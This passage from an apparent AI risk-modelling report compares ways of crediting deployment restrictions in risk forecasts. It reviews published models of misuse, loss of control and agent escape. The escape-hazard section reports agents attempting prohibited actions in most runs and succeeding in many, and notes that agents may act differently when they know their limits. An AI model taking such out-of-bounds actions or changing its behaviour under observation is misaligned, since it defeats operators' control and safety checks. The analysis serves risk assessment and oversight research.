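| Conditional estimate with triggers | 90% until a lapse, then 0% | 90% until a lapse, then 0% |

Full credit is appropriate for assessing risk on a particular day, and it is the easiest policy to check because the assessor only has to confirm that the restriction is in force. As a forecast, it assumes that the restriction will last, which is what the forecast is supposed to estimate. In the example with growing use, full credit implies that 10% of exposure will remain when the expected figure is 78%, so it understates the risk almost eightfold.

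At the other extreme, an assessor can ignore every restriction that the developer is free to lift. Over a long period of rapid growth, giving no credit is closer to the expected credit than giving full credit. But it makes a capped release look as risky as an open one, so a reader cannot see that the cap reduces risk. It also gives the developer no reason to keep the cap.

An assessor can credit a restriction only for as long as a law, court order or contract keeps it in place, which resembles the time limit in nuclear waste rules. This prevents developers from claiming credit for intentions alone. However, almost none of the restrictions in the duration table had a binding minimum term. The GPT-3 waitlist, for example, lasted 525 days but would have received no credit. A legal duty also doesn't stop a leak, so even the binding period may deserve less than full credit.

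Expected credit uses all the available information and is the only one of the five that gives an unbiased forecast, if its inputs are right. Its weakness is that the result depends heavily on those inputs. Using the lapse rate from the duration table changes the 22% in the example to 4%, and a developer that wanted a favourable result could choose comparison cases that produce one. The average also never matches the actual situation, because on any given day the cap removes either 90% of use or none of it, and safety staff need to know which.

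A conditional estimate gives one risk figure that applies while the cap is in force and another that applies if it lapses. The report also lists the events that require a revision, which for a capped agent might include a doubling of agent-hours or a new affordance. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes an expert workshop whose 22 participants generally agreed that changes in the evidence, and not the calendar alone, should prompt an update. The possible triggers listed in the paper include a much more capable model, a new kind of attack and the failure of a core assumption.

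Triggers work only if somebody notices the event and has the authority to respond. Stelling and colleagues found a framework that lists unexpected patterns of use after deployment as a key risk but sets no threshold at which the developer must act. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, looked for such gaps in developers' published safety documents and in regulation. They found a named authority that could expand a model's internal deployment before an audit, but none that could reduce it. They note that companies may have an authority who can do this without saying so publicly.

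A conditional estimate also leaves out the probability of a lapse, so a series of them can repeat the problem of the quarterly reports. Publishing the two conditional figures alongside the expected credit over the whole period the decision covers solves this. Staff can use the conditional figures to see the risk now and after a lapse, and decision-makers can use the expected credit to judge how much to rely on the restriction when they approve a release. A fixed expiry date is still worth adding, because slow drift may never set off a trigger.

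### How published AI risk models treat time

Most published models of AI risk leave out changes in exposure. Jackson and colleagues describe current models as snapshots, typically of one attack route against a fixed defence. They think it is technically feasible to let parts of a model change over time, but warn that this adds many parameters and more uncertainty. The number of possible correlations grows especially fast, since five parameters form ten pairs and ten form 45. They propose instead keeping each model static and replacing it often, although workshop participants doubted that the field had enough resources to keep up.

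That warning applies less to restrictions than to battles between attackers and defenders. The credit formula adds only a growth rate and a lapse rate to a static model, and an analyst can estimate both, at least roughly, from public data.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research organization SaferAI, presents the most developed quantitative method. It calculates yearly damage from misuse by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to cyberattacks. The number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each makes measures exposure, but the method uses a single value of it for the whole year.

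Murray and colleagues also ask their experts to assume that the AI model is available. One sample question concerns a criminal group "with full access to this LLM". Their estimate is therefore for an unrestricted AI model, and their risk model has no parameter for restrictions. An analyst could add one without rebuilding the risk model, by using average exposure over the year. If limited release removes 90% of use for 63 days and use is otherwise flat, average exposure over the year is 84% of the unrestricted level.

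A second acknowledged simplification is that the method does not measure the covariance between the number of attackers and their success rate. More people may attempt an attack when it is more likely to succeed. Omitting this can matter as much as in the example of the two models. If the number of attackers and the success rate are each equally likely to be 1 or 9 in some unit, and they rise and fall together, the average of their product is 41, but multiplying their averages gives 25.

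Wisakanto and colleagues use a coarser method, placing likelihoods in bands that each cover about an order of magnitude. This suits rare events with little data but works badly for uncertain credits. A nominal reduction of 90% moves a risk down one band, but an expected reduction of 22% usually leaves it in the same band. An assessor who enters the nominal figure will therefore report an improvement that the expected figure would not support.

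There are few numbers of any kind for loss of control. Carlucci and colleagues conclude that quantitative modelling breaks down at every stage, because there is no established way to divide the pathways into measurable steps, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of models' inclinations are immature. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) lists quantifying the current risk as a task for future research. These are strong objections to any precise figure for the per-use rate, but they affect the credit for a restriction less, because the rate cancels out of the formula unless it is connected with the lapse.

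In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write capability and control as functions of time and define the gap between them. But neither quantity has an agreed scale, as they acknowledge, so the gap helps organize questions but does not produce a probability.

Bouke's model of competing hazards is the most relevant to misaligned action. He models an agent that repeatedly attempts a task. Each attempt can end the run with authorized completion, a safe stop or an escape, which is an action with an effect outside the operator's limits. Otherwise the agent tries again until it runs out of allowed attempts. Exposure in this model is the number of attempts allowed within one run, so it covers a different timescale from growth in use over months and years.

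The two timescales are connected, because loosening a restriction often lets agents run for longer. Suppose that on each attempt an agent has a 1% chance of completing its task and a 1% chance of escaping, and never stops safely. With a budget of ten attempts, Bouke calculates a 9% chance of escape per run. With 100 attempts, the chance is 43%. An analyst who counted runs and kept the per-run rate at 9% would miss nearly all of this increase. Multiplying 9% by ten would overstate the risk, since many runs end in success before the agent uses all its attempts.

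Bouke warns that rates measured with one budget may not apply to another, because an agent that knows how many attempts remain may behave differently. This is another reason to distrust a record of safe behavior built up while run length was capped.

His model also separates the chance that an agent attempts something outside its limits from the chance that its environment lets the attempt succeed. In one study he cites, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%, so the environment or its safeguards stopped about half. If those safeguards lapsed, the rate of harmful actions could double without any change in the agent. In 20 of the 22 incidents he reviewed, the agent's action had an effect outside its sanctioned limits. But incident reports rarely include blocked attempts, so they cannot show how often safeguards work.

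Bouke gives bounds on the chance that at least one agent escapes when the agents' chances of escape are not independent. If each of N agents has a probability F of escaping, that chance is at least F and at most the smaller of N × F and 1. With 100,000 agents and a one-in-a-million chance each, it is between one in a million and one in ten. Lifting a cap on the number of agents raises only the upper bound.

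None of the 102 agent evaluations that Bouke audited recorded everything his model needs. Ninety did not state whether the agent knew its budget, and 79 did not distinguish running out of attempts from failure. His model can therefore guide data collection, but it cannot yet supply a per-use rate for a risk estimate.

*Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), which estimates the risk that attackers will exploit an organization's software, proposes adding a function to represent security controls becoming less effective over time. The survival probability e^(−ht) is a simple function of this type. It assumes a control is fully effective until it fails, so a control that weakens gradually would need a different curve.

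*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), on robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, offers a practical way to detect changes in exposure. At release, developers record the share of use they expect under each set of conditions. They later compare these shares with the ones they observe, and reassess the affected safety claims if the two diverge. In the paper's example, a fifth of the use moves to different conditions and the average success rate falls from 96.2% to 94.25%. Failures rise by about half, although the system performs as well as before under each set of conditions. A developer could do the same with agent sessions, sorting them by task, tools and level of supervision. This would reveal some changes in the average per-use rate that a count of sessions misses.
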